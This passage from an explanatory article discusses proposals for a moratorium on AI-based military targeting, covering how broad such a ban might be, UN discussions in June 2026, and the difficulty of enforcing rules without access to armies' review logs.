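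Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium on AI-based targeting. A pause would put the burden of proof on armies, which have published very little evidence that their systems spare civilians. But its scope would be hard to settle. A ban on scoring people by their phone records would stop the practice that most endangers someone like the bakery driver, while a ban on every use of AI in targeting would also remove software that translates a hospital director's reply, compares old and new pictures of a school, or warns that children have entered a house. A narrower moratorium on systems that nominate people as targets would be easier to defend, at least until independent testers have measured how often those systems are wrong.

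States have begun to discuss the wider subject of AI in the military domain, which includes decision-support systems. The United Nations held exchanges on it in June 2026, but these were not negotiations and created no obligations.

Any rule for software that recommends targets would also be hard to enforce from outside. Inspectors can count missiles and examine a drone, but they can't tell from a crater whether an analyst or a program first proposed the target. For that, they would need the army's logs of its reviews. The Senate committee's draft would require some of these records, if the Pentagon applied it to such software. Investigators outside the command would also need access to the records, and the Pentagon has not yet published even its own findings on Minab.
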